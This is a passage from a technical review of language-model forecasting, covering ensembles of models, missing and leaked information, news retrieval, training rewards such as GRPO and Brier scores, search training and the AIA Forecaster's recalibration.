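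Combining models helps most when they are about as accurate as each other and make different errors. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) proves that if errors were independent, the best team would consist of the most accurate models. Aitchison and colleagues looked for the best way to divide five forecasts among five models on 113 Metaculus questions. The best team used four of the models, and leaving out Grok 4 worsened its score the most, although Grok 4 was only the third most accurate model. The experiment allowed at most three forecasts per model, so it could not have chosen all five from the same one. It also selected and scored the teams on the same questions, which favors lucky combinations.

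Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, combined pairs of weaker models, using weights learned on separate questions. In 11 of 16 groups of models, at least one pair matched or beat the group's strongest model. But each group had about 70 pairs, so someone who had to choose a pair in advance should expect worse results. Adding more models did not consistently help.

Adding a much noisier model can make an equal-weight average worse than the better model alone. If one model has a noise variance of 0.02 and another has independent noise with a variance of 0.08, the noise variance of their mean is (0.02 + 0.08)/4 = 0.025. When the noise is independent and the models are otherwise equal, adding the second model helps only if its noise variance is less than three times that of the first. If their noise has a correlation of 0.5, the limit falls to about 1.7 times. In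 *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026), people and 20 language models ranked new ventures by their prospects, and every combination did worse than the best single model, possibly because the forecasters differed in skill.

Different models can still share an error if they all read the same articles. According to *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, giving each model a different part of the evidence prevents herding and leads to more substantial revisions when the models discuss their forecasts.

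## Missing information

The remedy for missing information depends on why it is missing. The earlier question about WorldAtlas, whose static maps would show the name "Gulf of America" only if someone edited them, illustrates four possible reasons.

Some of the evidence did not exist yet, such as an editor's later decision about the maps. Other evidence existed, but an agent could miss it if its searches never found a page showing that the maps were static.

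An agent can also fail to use evidence it has retrieved. In the run that ended at 0.28, the agent used the signs of static maps only in its closing reasoning. If it had answered just before that, a better search would not have helped, because it had already found the evidence.

Finally, an agent can give evidence too little or too much weight. When the agent did consider the static maps, its probability fell from 0.65 to 0.28, which is a 4.8-fold drop in the odds. By Bayes' rule, this is correct if static maps are 4.8 times as common among websites that keep the old name as among websites that adopt the new one. The probability should have fallen to 0.48 if they are only twice as common, and to 0.16 if they are ten times as common. One question is not enough to tell which ratio is right.

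The information parameter γ in the BIN model does not distinguish between the reasons a forecast is missing information. Suppose that one group of signals accounts for 0.2 of the variance of the truth. A forecaster gives the same forecasts whether it answers before these signals exist, never finds them, or finds them but ignores them. In each case, γ is 0.2 lower than it would be if the forecaster used the signals correctly.

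Giving signals the wrong weight also changes the noise estimate. Compared with ignoring the signals, giving them half their proper weight raises γ by 0.10 and lowers the noise δ by 0.05. Giving them 1.5 times their proper weight raises γ by 0.30 and δ by 0.15, so overreaction to real evidence looks like extra information combined with extra noise.

Separating the cases takes experiments that change the evidence:

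| Why information is missing | Experiment |
|---|---|
| The evidence did not exist yet | Ask again at later dates, each time with all the evidence available by then |
| The agent did not retrieve it | Add the missing document to the prompt |
| The agent retrieved it but did not use it | Remove the document and see whether the forecast changes |
| The agent gave it the wrong weight | Compare the size of the change with Bayes' rule, or with outcomes over many questions |

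If removing a document does not change the forecast, the model may have ignored the document, or another document may contain the same facts.

### Adding news to the prompt

In November 2025, *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* tested GPT-5, GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 on 150 questions from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, 25 on each of six topics. Each model answered every question once from memory and once with up to ten news snippets published before the question was created. The table shows how often their yes-or-no answers were right, averaged over the four models.

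| Topic | Without news | With news |
|---|---|---|
| Finance | 47% | 59% |
| Sports | 52% | 59% |
| Politics | 67% | 68% |
| Geopolitics | 85% | 80% |
| Technology | 68% | 58% |
| Entertainment | 63% | 49% |

Overall accuracy hardly changed (64% without news and 62% with it), but news appeared to help on finance and sports and to hurt on technology and entertainment. However, the samples are so small that one question moves a model's accuracy on a topic by four percentage points, and a few unusual questions could have affected all four models at once.

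The effect also depended on the model. News improved GPT-5's Brier score on five of the six topics but worsened Claude 3.7 Sonnet's on four. These scores may be unreliable. On geopolitics without news, GPT-4.1 had a Brier score of 0.40 although 88% of its answers were right. If each probability had been on the same side of 50% as the answer, the score could not have been above 0.34. The model probably sometimes gave its confidence in its answer instead of the probability of "yes". GPT-5's scores don't show this contradiction, but the same error could have affected them.

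The study identifies three ways in which news misled the models. The first is recency bias. A model correctly answered that the S&P 500 would not be above 6,050 on June 13, but changed its answer after reading headlines about record highs. The second is rumor anchoring. A model correctly answered that US tariffs on China would not exceed 150% by the end of June, then changed its answer because of headlines that called such an increase likely. The third is definition drift. One question asked whether applications to MATS, an academic program, would open in March. The search returned articles about the Mid-America Trucking Show, which has the same initials, and the model answered about the trade show instead.

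In the first two examples, the model seems to have given relevant evidence too much weight. In the third, it treated irrelevant articles as evidence, which adds noise. The study gives examples of these failures but does not count them, so it is unclear how much of the lost accuracy each one explains.

*LLM-as-a-Prophet* reports a similar test on 100 events from Prophet Arena, a benchmark that uses live questions from the prediction market Kalshi. The models forecast with news articles, with the market price, with both, or with neither. On average, they did best with both and worst with neither. They did only slightly worse with the price alone than with both, probably because the price reflected most of what was in the articles. News helped more on politics than on sports, but in the November study it helped more on sports. Neither study is large enough to settle which topics benefit.

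In Prophet Arena, a separate search agent gives every model the same articles. Differences between models therefore come from what they already know and how they use the evidence, not from how well they search. A language model graded their written reasoning on a scale from 1 to 5. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash both scored 3.66 for extracting evidence from the articles, but GPT-5 scored 4.14 for combining it and Gemini scored 3.19. When people graded a sample of the reasoning, their average grades were within half a point of the language model's. The gap of almost a full point in combining evidence is therefore probably real, but smaller gaps may not be.

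Models can also misremember past events. The researchers tested models' recall of 100 past Kalshi events from before their training data ended. Recall was best for entertainment. On weather and politics, the supposed memories of Llama 4 Scout and Gemini 2.5 Flash were almost all wrong. A base rate estimated from such memories may be wrong even when the prompt includes high-quality news.

### Updating a forecast

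When new evidence arrives, a forecast should move in the right direction and by the right amount. *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (Yuan, Ding and Vlachos, 2025) tested this with 1,613 examples, each pairing a Metaculus question with a later news item. A model estimated the probability as of the day the question opened, then again with the news item and its date in the prompt. The researchers compared the change in the model's estimate with the change in the Metaculus community's forecast between the same two dates.

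When six small models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, stated probabilities, their forecasts moved in the same direction as the community's (up, down or unchanged) in only 22% to 35% of cases. Choosing one of the three directions at random would match the community a third of the time.

The models did better when the researchers asked only which way the news should move the forecast. The 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 then matched the community in 49% of cases, compared with 34% when it stated probabilities. It may therefore have understood some of the news without changing its probability to reflect it, which is a problem with weighting the news rather than retrieving it. But the larger models often answered that the forecast should stay the same, and some of the improvement may come from those answers.

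When the same model received every news item between the two dates instead of only the latest, agreement on its stated probabilities fell from 34% to 30%. Adding the community's forecast to the prompt made no measurable difference.

Yuan and colleagues conclude that language models respond too weakly to new evidence, but their design makes this hard to establish. The models answered on a scale from 1 to 10, which hides any change smaller than about ten percentage points. The community had also reacted to everything that happened between the two dates, while the models in the main test saw only one news item, so a smaller change may have been right for them. Results from models of this size are also weak evidence about the much larger models that now compete with professional forecasters.

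Prophet Arena had larger models forecast each event several times, with each new forecast made halfway between the previous one and the deadline. The market's Brier score improved as the deadline approached, partly because new evidence appeared. Several models scored better than the market long before the deadline, but the market was better near the deadline.

*LLM-as-a-Prophet* attributes this reversal to the market's faster reaction to breaking news. That can't be the whole explanation, because the models had the current price. A model that copied the price would have done as well as the market, so the models lost accuracy near the deadline by giving the price too little weight.

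On questions that resolved "yes", the models also usually gave lower probabilities than the market price implied. Llama 4 Scout rarely gave a probability near 100%, even when the market was almost certain. The comparison leaves out questions that resolved "no", so it does not show whether the models were hedging toward 50% or leaning toward "no".

### Missing news that looks like bias

If a model misses good news and bad news equally, the resulting errors tend to cancel across many questions. If it misses mainly bad news, its forecasts will be too high on average, and a comparison with outcomes will show an upward bias.

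Cao, Wang and Yi (2026), in *When LLMs Go Abroad*, found what looks like this problem in forecasts for 4,978 companies on the Shanghai and Shenzhen stock exchanges. They asked ChatGPT (GPT-4.1) and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 to predict each company's share price and earnings per share at the end of 2024, about six months after both models' training data reportedly ended. The models could not search the web.

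ChatGPT's price forecasts were 2.42 yuan higher than DeepSeek's on average, or about 12.5% of the average actual price. Its earnings forecasts were 0.40 yuan per share higher. Its absolute errors were also larger, by 12% for prices and 68% for earnings.

The likely reason is that American media cover few of these companies. From mid-2022 to mid-2024, the average company appeared in 27 substantial articles in the Chinese financial press and fewer than two in the American press. The Chinese articles were negative more often than positive, while the American ones leaned slightly positive. If ChatGPT learned mainly from American sources, it would have missed more bad news than good.

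The direction of the gap depended on whether good or bad news was missing. The researchers' estimates imply that ChatGPT's price forecast would be about 3 yuan higher than DeepSeek's for a company whose bad news appeared only in China, and about 0.7 yuan lower for a company whose good news appeared only there. Correcting for bias by subtracting 2.4 yuan from every ChatGPT forecast would remove the average gap, but it would widen the gap from about 0.7 to 3.1 yuan for companies whose good news ChatGPT had missed.

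Cao and colleagues closed the gap by giving both models summaries of all the Chinese articles about each company from the two years before the training data ended. The remaining differences, −0.80 yuan for prices and 0.02 yuan for earnings, were not statistically significant. Almost all of the change came from ChatGPT, whose price forecasts fell by about 3.2 yuan. DeepSeek's forecasts hardly changed, which would be expected if it had already learned the news in training, but also if it made no use of the summaries.

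Other tests make it less likely that ChatGPT is simply more optimistic. The two models' forecasts did not differ significantly for 5,844 American companies or for 100 invented companies with Chinese-sounding names. Asking in Mandarin reduced the price gap by about a third.

Web search helped less than supplying the news directly, reducing the gap by 78% for prices and 74% for earnings. These figures may overstate what search contributed. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025, after the date of the predicted prices, so the search could have found the actual prices unless the researchers excluded later pages.

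The news experiment shows that missing news can explain why ChatGPT was more optimistic than DeepSeek. But it compares the two models with each other, not with actual prices and earnings, so it doesn't show how much the news improved ChatGPT's accuracy.

### Leakage that looks like information

In a test on past events, a language model may have memorized the outcome, and the BIN model will count this as information. Suppose a language model answers 100 questions, half of which resolve "yes". It has memorized the outcomes of ten, five of them "yes", and answers 0.5 to the rest. Its Brier score is 0.225 instead of 0.25. In the covariance identity, its bias and noise are both zero, so the whole improvement counts as information. The scores would be the same if it had instead found decisive evidence on those ten questions.

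Researchers often try to stop a model from using later information by telling it to ignore everything after a certain date. In the Federal Reserve working paper *Total Recall?*, Crane, Karra and Soto (2025) tested whether Claude 3.5 Sonnet could reconstruct what forecasters knew in the past by asking it for the first published figure for US economic growth in each quarter. Statisticians often revise these figures later. The model's answers resembled a mixture of about two thirds the first figure and one third the revised one. A model told to forecast from a past date may therefore start from figures that nobody had at the time.

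The researchers also asked Claude which data were already public on each day of a 60-week period beginning in January 2014. Claude named the latest month available for each of 13 monthly indicators, such as inflation and unemployment, and answered every question ten times. On 20.2% of days, more than half of its answers about at least one indicator named a month whose data officials had not yet released. In early January 2015, for example, it confidently treated the December unemployment rate as already public, but the report came out unusually late, on January 9.

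Crane and colleagues then told Claude to forecast one quarter ahead using only what people knew at the time. Its forecasts were only modestly less accurate than its answers when it could use everything it remembered, and often somewhat better than those of professional forecasters. This is suspicious but doesn't prove leakage, since Claude's memory of the actual figures was imperfect. Claude also made the opposite mistake of treating published data as unavailable, which would make its forecasts worse.

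Eliseev and Seleznev (2026) devised a more direct check in *Fake Date Tests*. They gave a model current figures for US interest rates, growth and inflation, and asked for a forecast one year ahead. They told it to use no other knowledge from the three years before the forecast date, or from any later time. A second prompt had the same figures and instruction, but moved the forecast date to February 2030. If the model obeys the instruction, the two sets of forecasts should match.

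The researchers ran the test for 80 dates between 2005 and 2025, with 100 forecasts for each version. All three models (Kimi-K2, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3.1) failed it for all three economic variables. Given the figures from November 2008, for example, the models forecast lower interest rates, growth and inflation for the real date than for 2030. In most of the answers the researchers read, the models interpreted the figures as the start of a recession when given the real date.

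Failing the test shows that the instruction did not work, but it doesn't show that the models used their knowledge of the outcome. Kimi-K2 often mentioned the financial stress and interest-rate cuts that preceded November 2008, which the prompt ruled out but a real forecaster at the time would have known about. The researchers found few direct references to events after the forecast date, although a model can use such knowledge without mentioning it. They also varied the future date to check whether models were reacting to the year 2030 itself. In most cases, this changed the forecasts much less than switching from the real date to 2030 did.

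A test can reveal answers that the model hasn't memorized. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) describe how the choice of questions can do this. Suppose a test in 2025 includes only resolved questions, and one of them, written in 2021, asks whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have reached that age in 2026, so the question could have been resolved by 2025 only if the answer was "no". Paleka, Goel and colleagues found this kind of flaw in at least 3.8% of the questions in one published data set and at least 10% in another. Questions written from later news articles can also contain clues. In one set of such questions, even simple classifiers got more than 80% of the yes-or-no questions right.

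Search engines are another source of leakage. A search for Nihon Hidankyo, the winner of the 2024 Nobel Peace Prize, still returned a page that mentioned the prize when it was limited to the months before the announcement. Removing such pages does not fully solve the problem, because today's search engines may rank old pages using what later became important. A search for "Wuhan" limited to the period before December 2018 prominently showed the city's virology institute, which became widely known only during the COVID-19 pandemic.

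### Tests without leakage

The safest design is to ask about future events and wait for the outcomes, as Prophet Arena, ForecastBench and FutureEval do. This prevents a model from remembering the answer, but the test can still measure access to live information instead of forecasting skill. For example, some sports markets stay open during a game, so Prophet Arena excludes forecasts from the last three hours before an event resolves.

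Paleka and colleagues recommend that tests on past events use only questions for which every possible answer could have been confirmed by the time of the test. The question about Queen Elizabeth would break this rule in 2025, because nobody could yet have confirmed a "yes". The events should also come after the model's release, or at least several months after the reported end of its training data, since developers do not guarantee that date. GPT-4o's reported date was October 2023, but when the researchers told it that its knowledge ended in November, it gave the correct date of a meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi that month. The answer may have been a guess, because the press had already discussed a visit. The study of Chinese companies also relies on reported dates, and both of its models were released after the end of 2024.

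If the model needs to search, it should search a fixed archive of pages with reliable dates. A simple keyword search, or a ranking model from the period, keeps later events from influencing the ranking, but it may find less of the relevant evidence, which would make the model seem less informed than it would be with a modern search engine.

Even a test without leakage can overstate how well a model will forecast next year. A model asked about 2010 has read histories, official reports and commentary about the preceding years, but it knows much less about the months just before a current forecast. Eliseev and Seleznev designed a second test to check for this advantage by moving the limit on the model's knowledge up to the forecast date. They did not run it because its results are hard to interpret unless the model passes the first test, and no model did.

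## What training, search, aggregation and recalibration each change

Developers can make a forecasting system more accurate by training the model or by changing what it reads, how many forecasts they combine, and how they adjust the result. Most studies of such changes report a single score before and after, which does not show whether bias, noise or missing information fell. To estimate these separately, Turtel and colleagues fitted the BIN model to a language model's forecasts before and after training.

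### Five rewards with the same ideal answer

Five copies of GPT-OSS-120B were trained on 7,076 questions about news events, with eight rollouts per question. The copies differed only in the reward. Three used the log score, the Brier score and the spherical score, respectively. The spherical score divides *p*, the probability given to the actual outcome, by √(*p*² + (1 − *p*)²). The other two used scores from the beta family, which work like the Brier score but weight some probabilities more than others. Beta(2,8) puts the most weight on low probabilities, and Beta(8,8) on those near 0.5.

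All five scores are proper, so the same honest forecast is best under any of them. But training depends on how much better one rollout scores than another, and that gap differs across the five scores. The table shows how much reward a forecast gains from the same 25-point improvement from two starting probabilities when the event happens.

| Reward | From 0.05 to 0.30 | From 0.60 to 0.85 | Ratio |
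|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 1.79 | 0.35 | 5.1 |
| Brier | 0.41 | 0.14 | 3.0 |
| Spherical | 0.34 | 0.15 | 2.2 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.61 | 0.001 | 456 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.5 |

Training corrects the forecast of 0.05 about five times as strongly as the forecast of 0.60 under the log reward, and half as strongly under Beta(8,8). With unlimited data and training, these differences should not matter because every reward would lead to the same forecasts. Here training lasted only 200 steps of 32 questions each, less than one pass through the data, so the models' forecasts were still well short of the ideal and differed by reward.

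### What the training changed

The next table gives results on 965 later questions. The last three columns are percentages of the untrained model's Brier score, as the BIN model estimates it. A positive number means the component helped.

| Reward | Brier score, single answers | Brier score, median of five | Bias | Noise | Information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.1861 | 0.1788 | | | |
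| Log | 0.1653 | 0.1627 | 6.06% | 2.60% | 1.29% |
| Brier | 0.1648 | 0.1610 | 5.75% | 0.44% | 3.70% |
| Spherical | 0.1680 | 0.1648 | 6.35% | −0.38% | 2.16% |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.1677 | 0.1645 | 6.63% | 0.36% | 1.90% |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.1731 | 0.1701 | 3.73% | −1.57% | 3.68% |

Lower bias made the largest contribution under every reward. With the log reward, it accounted for about 61% of the estimated improvement, lower noise for 26% and more information for 13%. With the Brier reward, the shares were 58% for bias, 4% for noise and 37% for information. In the Good Judgment Project, by contrast, training human forecasters mostly reduced noise.

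Some of the reduction in bias may come from the models learning that most questions in this set resolve "no". About the same share of questions resolved "yes" in training (27.0%) as in the test (28.5%). A model that learns to expect "no" from questions of this kind will look less biased on the test, and the trained models did give many more low probabilities than the untrained one. The same habit would make forecasts worse on a set where half the answers are "yes", but nobody has tested these five models on such a set.

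The log and Brier rewards produced scores that differed by only 0.0005, which is too little to mean anything. When Turtel and colleagues repeated the training with three random seeds for each reward, the log-trained models averaged 0.1651 and the Brier-trained models averaged 0.1662, but individual Brier-trained models ranged from 0.1635 to 0.1682.

The difference in components replicated better. Across the three seeds, the Brier-trained models gained 2.46% over the log-trained ones from more information, but lost 2.28% to more noise and 1.19% to more bias. Each difference had an estimated probability above 0.999 of being real. However, the BIN model also gives higher estimates of both information and noise when a forecaster merely exaggerates. AUC, which is unaffected by exaggeration, averaged 0.7395 for both groups, and the Brier-trained models were worse calibrated, so their extra information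 may be mostly exaggeration. The Brier-trained model had a higher AUC in the main comparison (0.751 against 0.741), but that may have been luck, since one of the three repeat runs reached 0.752 and the other two only 0.733.

Comparing single answers with the median of five measures sampling noise without relying on the BIN model. Before training, the median improved the score by 0.0073. A mean of five would remove four fifths of the sampling noise, so if the median works about as well, sampling noise made up roughly 0.009 of the untrained model's score, or 5%. After training, the median improved the score by only 0.0026 to 0.0038, so sampling noise had fallen by roughly half or more under every reward. One reason may be that the trained forecasts were closer to 0, where the same variation in a model's assessment changes the probability less.

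The Beta(8,8) model had less sampling noise than the untrained model, but its overall noise was higher by the BIN estimate. The added noise must therefore repeat from run to run. Overconfidence is a likely source, since this model was almost as badly calibrated as the untrained one (0.095 against 0.110).

The experiment used one base model, one set of questions and one set of training parameters, which may suit some rewards better than others. The comparison also does not hold computing effort constant, because answers averaged 363 tokens (word fragments) under the spherical reward and 2,692 under Beta(8,8), although the model that wrote the most did worst. Three of the five authors work for Lightning Rod Labs, whose software generated the questions, and the other two, Satopää and Tetlock, helped develop the BIN model. A replication by an outside group would be useful.

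Mantic, a forecasting company, trained the same base model on about 10,000 questions. In Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)*, it reports that training was more stable with the Brier reward than with the log reward, possibly because the Brier score has a worst possible value. Turtel and colleagues had no such trouble with the log reward, perhaps because they capped their probabilities, which also limits the log score.

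### How a proper score can teach overconfidence

A training algorithm can distort even a proper reward. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the most common algorithm for this kind of training, subtracts the group's average reward from each rollout's reward and then divides by the group's standard deviation. The division does little harm in mathematics, where an answer is right or wrong, but considerable harm in forecasting.

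Suppose an event has a 70% chance, and two rollouts answer 0.65 and 0.75. Under the Brier reward, the higher answer scores 0.06 more if the event happens and 0.14 less if it doesn't. The two answers do equally well on average, since 0.7 × 0.06 = 0.3 × 0.14, so training favors neither. Dividing the rewards by their standard deviation makes both gaps the same size. The higher answer still scores better 70% of the time, so training now pushes the forecast up. The same thing happens with 0.85 and 0.95, so the forecast keeps rising until it reaches the top of the scale.

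In a simulation with 20 kinds of event, Bereket and Leskovec (2025, *Uncalibrated Reasoning*) found that standard GRPO taught a minimal model to give the highest available probability to every event with a chance above 50% and the lowest to every other. They then trained a small language model to predict whether suppressing one gene would strongly affect a cell. Its expected calibration error was 0.29 with GRPO's usual division by the standard deviation of rewards and 0.04 without it, although it answered nearly the same share of yes-or-no questions correctly (67% and 68%).

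In *AlphaBet*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison on prediction-market questions with several possible answers. They show mathematically that with more than two options, the division can sharpen forecasts, flatten them or shift probability from one option to another; in their runs, it sharpened them. This mainly harmed reliability, as measured by Murphy's decomposition, and accuracy hardly changed. Under the BIN model, this overconfidence would count as noise, but averaging rollouts would not remove it. Turtel and colleagues and Mantic both left the division out.

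### Outcomes or prices as labels

A model can be trained to match either event outcomes or market prices. Outcomes are correct on average, but a single outcome is a noisy estimate of an event's probability. For an event with a 30% chance, the outcome is 0 or 1, and its expected squared distance from 0.30 is 0.21. A market price that is ten points off has a squared distance of only 0.01. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* describes the choice between these targets as trading variance for bias.

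Whether market prices or outcomes are better to train on depends on how many similar events the training data contain. Over *N* comparable events, the squared error of the average outcome falls to 0.21/*N*, but a ten-point error shared by all the prices stays at 0.01, so outcomes are the better guide from about 21 events onwards. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reaches the same conclusion with a more detailed model. It recommends prices for rare events, such as presidential elections, and outcomes for common ones. Training only on prices also makes it hard for a model to beat the market.

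Training labels can be a compromise between the market price and the outcome. Lee and colleagues describe an earlier system that accepted any forecast between the market price and a point 15 percentage points closer to the outcome. If the price was 60% and the event happened, anything from 60% to 75% counted as correct. They also suggest using a later price as the label. A question asked in December could use the February price, which reflects two months of news but not the luck of the final result. In their simulations, this sometimes worked better than either the December price or the outcome.

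The experimental evidence on whether to train models on probabilities or outcomes is weaker than it first appears. In *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, Levy gave a small model arithmetic problems with answers between 25 and 75. In one condition, he rewarded the model for coming close to the answer. In the other, he treated the answer as a percentage chance, drew a random "yes" or "no" with that chance, and rewarded the model for coming close to the draw. After 512 problems, the model got 75% right in the first condition and about 65% in the second. Rewarding it only for using the right format did no worse than the second condition, at about 67.5%. On real events, models he trained on outcomes ended up answering 50% to everything.

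Levy concluded that outcomes are too noisy a label for training at this scale, but in a note added in October 2026 he says that using GRPO with division by the standard deviation weakens his results for outcomes. His models did better when trained on market prices, but he also scored them by their distance from market prices, so the test shows that they learned to imitate the market, not that they forecast events well.

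Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) got good results from outcomes alone in *Future-as-Label*. They trained Qwen3-32B on 5,120 questions generated from news articles, using the log score and no division. They tested it on 500 later questions of the same kind and on 293 that people wrote for Metaculus.

| | Metaculus: Brier score | Metaculus: calibration error | Generated: Brier score | Generated: calibration error |
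|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, one answer | 0.247 | 0.218 | 0.243 | 0.173 |
| Qwen3-32B, median of seven | 0.239 | 0.229 | 0.248 | 0.186 |
| Qwen3-32B, trained, one answer | 0.179 | 0.104 | 0.198 | 0.060 |
| Qwen3-235B, one answer | 0.211 | 0.191 | 0.226 | 0.170 |

The median of seven answers was slightly better than one answer on the Metaculus questions and slightly worse on the others. Sampling noise was therefore a small part of the untrained model's error, and training must have reduced an error that the seven answers shared. The large fall in calibration error suggests that this shared error was a tilt or overconfidence, but without a BIN analysis or an AUC we cannot say how much information the model gained. The untrained model was also barely better than always answering 0.5, so it had a lot of room to improve.

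Another language model decided how each generated question had resolved. *Future-as-Label* describes that model's mistakes as a source of noise, and acknowledges that automated resolution may also introduce bias. Even random mistakes can bias the forecasts. If 5% of the labels are wrong at random, events with a 10% chance will appear to happen 14% of the time (0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.05), and the trained model will learn to answer 0.14. If the resolving model mostly misses obscure events that did happen, the forecasts will be biased towards "no". Generated test questions would not reveal either error, because the same model resolved them, so the Metaculus questions are a better check.

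In *Curating the Future*, training directly on questions generated from daily news made a model worse, and it improved only after the researchers carefully selected the questions. Their trained model, described in *OpenForecaster*, also became more logically consistent on most tests. The profit a trader could make from its inconsistencies fell by 75% for questions about whether two events would both happen and by 33% for rewordings, but rose by 46% for an event and its opposite. That rise could come from more sampling noise or a stronger tendency to answer "yes", and the totals don't show which.

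### Training a model to search

In most of these experiments, the researchers supplied any evidence the model had, so training could only change how the model used it. The models that Levy trained on the outcomes of real events could look up Wikipedia articles, but they learned only to answer 50%. *AlphaBet* trains a model, GLM-4.5-Air, that searches a dated news archive itself. The model forecasts each event on several dates before the outcome is known. Training lowered its Brier score from 0.731 to 0.626 on 230 later events. These scores sum the squared errors for every option, so they can be as high as 2 and can't be compared with scores for yes-or-no questions.

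The researchers tested whether the model had become better at finding evidence or at using it. They saved the articles it found before and after training, then gave each set to several models that could not search.

| Model making the forecast | No articles | Articles found before training | Articles found after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5-Air, untrained | 0.801 | 0.702 | 0.686 |
| GLM-4.5-Air, trained | 0.765 | 0.642 | 0.628 |
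| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.763 | 0.649 | 0.638 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.725 | 0.623 | 0.612 |

Better articles improved every model's score by 0.011 to 0.016. Replacing the untrained model with the trained one, with the same articles, improved it by about 0.06, so roughly four fifths of the combined gain came from training. More than half of the gain from training appeared even without articles and must therefore reflect better default probabilities. Only the rest can come from reading the evidence more skilfully. This is the most direct measurement so far of how training affects missing information, though it does not separate bias from noise.

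Training on several forecast dates per event also helped. A version of the model trained on one date per event, with the same number of updates, scored 0.668. The difference was largest for forecasts made more than two weeks before the outcome (0.072) and smallest for those made in the last three days (0.017).

A model trained only on evidence that others have collected may get worse at collecting its own. After training with the OpenForecaster method, GLM-4.5-Air made 8.3 searches and other tool calls per forecast, down from 12.4. Its score improved on one benchmark, from 0.612 to 0.583, but worsened on the other, from 0.731 to 0.765. Training still helps more when the model has good evidence. Mantic's model gained seven points on Metaculus's baseline score (where 100 is perfect) when it trained with research summaries and forecasting tools, and three when it trained without them. Part of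 each gain may again come from learning the base rate. On the same test, answering every question with 18.8%, the share that resolved "yes" in the previous tournament, would score 22.3, while answering 50% would score zero.

Models can benefit from search without special training. In *Forecast-Dojo*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models with and without research tools, and the tools improved every model's Brier score. With tools, the average score improved from 0.670 in the first third of an event's life to 0.606 in the last third. Without them it stayed flat, which is consistent with the improvement coming from new evidence. The best model scored 0.546 and the market 0.498.

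### The AIA Forecaster, part by part

Alur and colleagues built a system that combines search, ten independent forecasts, a supervisor and recalibration, each aimed at a different kind of error. They tested the parts on ForecastBench questions.

| Change | Brier score before | Brier score after | What the change is meant to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let the model search | 0.1230 | 0.1140 | Find missing information |
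| Average ten forecasts instead of using one | 0.1182 | 0.1140 | Remove sampling noise |
| Use the supervisor instead of the mean | 0.1140 | 0.1125 | Settle disagreements with new evidence |
| Recalibrate the mean | 0.1140 | 0.1076 | Undo hedging towards 0.5 |

The scores are measured, but most of the components in the last column are inferred. The component follows from the arithmetic only for averaging, because the mean of several runs of one system differs from a single run only in having less sampling noise.

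How much search helps depends on how the model searches. With the weaker of two search services and three queries fixed in advance, the score was 0.1217, hardly better than without search. Letting the model choose each query after reading the previous results improved it to 0.1182. With the better service, the score was 0.1174 with fixed queries and 0.1140 when the model chose them. Alur and colleagues suggest that earlier studies found no benefit from search because they used fixed queries and often gave the model the market price, which already reflects much of the news. On the 76 market questions, search improved the score from 0.116 to 0.085 when the model wasn't given the price and from 0.103 to 0.075 when it was.

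When search is tested on past events, leaked information from after the forecast date can inflate its measured benefit. With GPT-OSS-120B as the underlying model, the system scored 0.1076 on the researchers' set of market questions, better than the market, but 17% of its searches returned such information. The researchers' main model, o3, had much less of this problem. Replacing its forecasts with 0.5 on every question with several suspicious searches worsened the score by only 0.0007, far less than the gain from search.

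The system was also tested on open markets, where leakage was impossible. On the 64 markets that closed within days, it scored 0.100 with search and 0.361 without it. A lack of evidence alone can't explain the second score, because a forecaster who knows nothing can get 0.25 by always answering 0.5. Without search the model must have been confidently wrong, perhaps because it relied on outdated information. So search here both supplied missing information and removed errors that the BIN model would count as bias or noise.

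The supervisor's contribution is the least certain. Two simpler versions did worse than the mean. One picked the best of the ten forecasts (0.1191), and the other read all ten and wrote its own (0.1168), often giving too much weight to outliers. The successful version runs new searches, and its forecast replaces the mean only when it reports high confidence. Either feature could explain the improvement, and the researchers did not test them separately. The gain over the mean is also small and may disappear after recalibration, since the recalibrated mean and the full system with the supervisor both scored 0.1076.

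Combining the system's forecasts with market prices helped on one set of questions but not on another. On 1,610 forecasts, a mixture with a weight of 0.33 on the system (95% interval 0.12 to 0.47) beat the market. On the 76 ForecastBench questions, where the system was already well ahead, adding the price worsened the score slightly, from 0.075 to 0.079. Alur and colleagues take the first result as evidence that the system's forecasts contain information missing from market prices. That is plausible, but mixing two forecasts based on the same information can also help if their noise differs. The 1,610 forecasts cover only 322 markets, at five dates each, so the weights may be less certain than the interval suggests.

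### What recalibration can and cannot fix

The recalibration formula, which multiplies the log-odds by *a*, can also be written as

new probability = *p*ᵃ / (*p*ᵃ + (1 − *p*)ᵃ).

The AIA Forecaster uses *a* = √3. The formula adds no evidence and keeps the forecasts in the same order, so AUC doesn't change, but the BIN model's estimate of information would rise.

The formula pushes forecasts away from 0.5, so it helps a system that is too cautious and harms one that is overconfident. If events with an 85% chance get forecasts of 0.60, the formula raises those forecasts to 0.67 and removes almost half of the avoidable error, which falls from 0.063 to 0.033. But if events that get forecasts of 0.90 happen only 71% of the time, the formula raises the forecasts to 0.98 and doubles the avoidable error from 0.036 to 0.072. Most of the gain for Alur and colleagues came from forecasts of 0.2 to 0.4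 and 0.6 to 0.8. The formula changes forecasts near 0.5 very little, and those near 0 or 1 have little room to improve.

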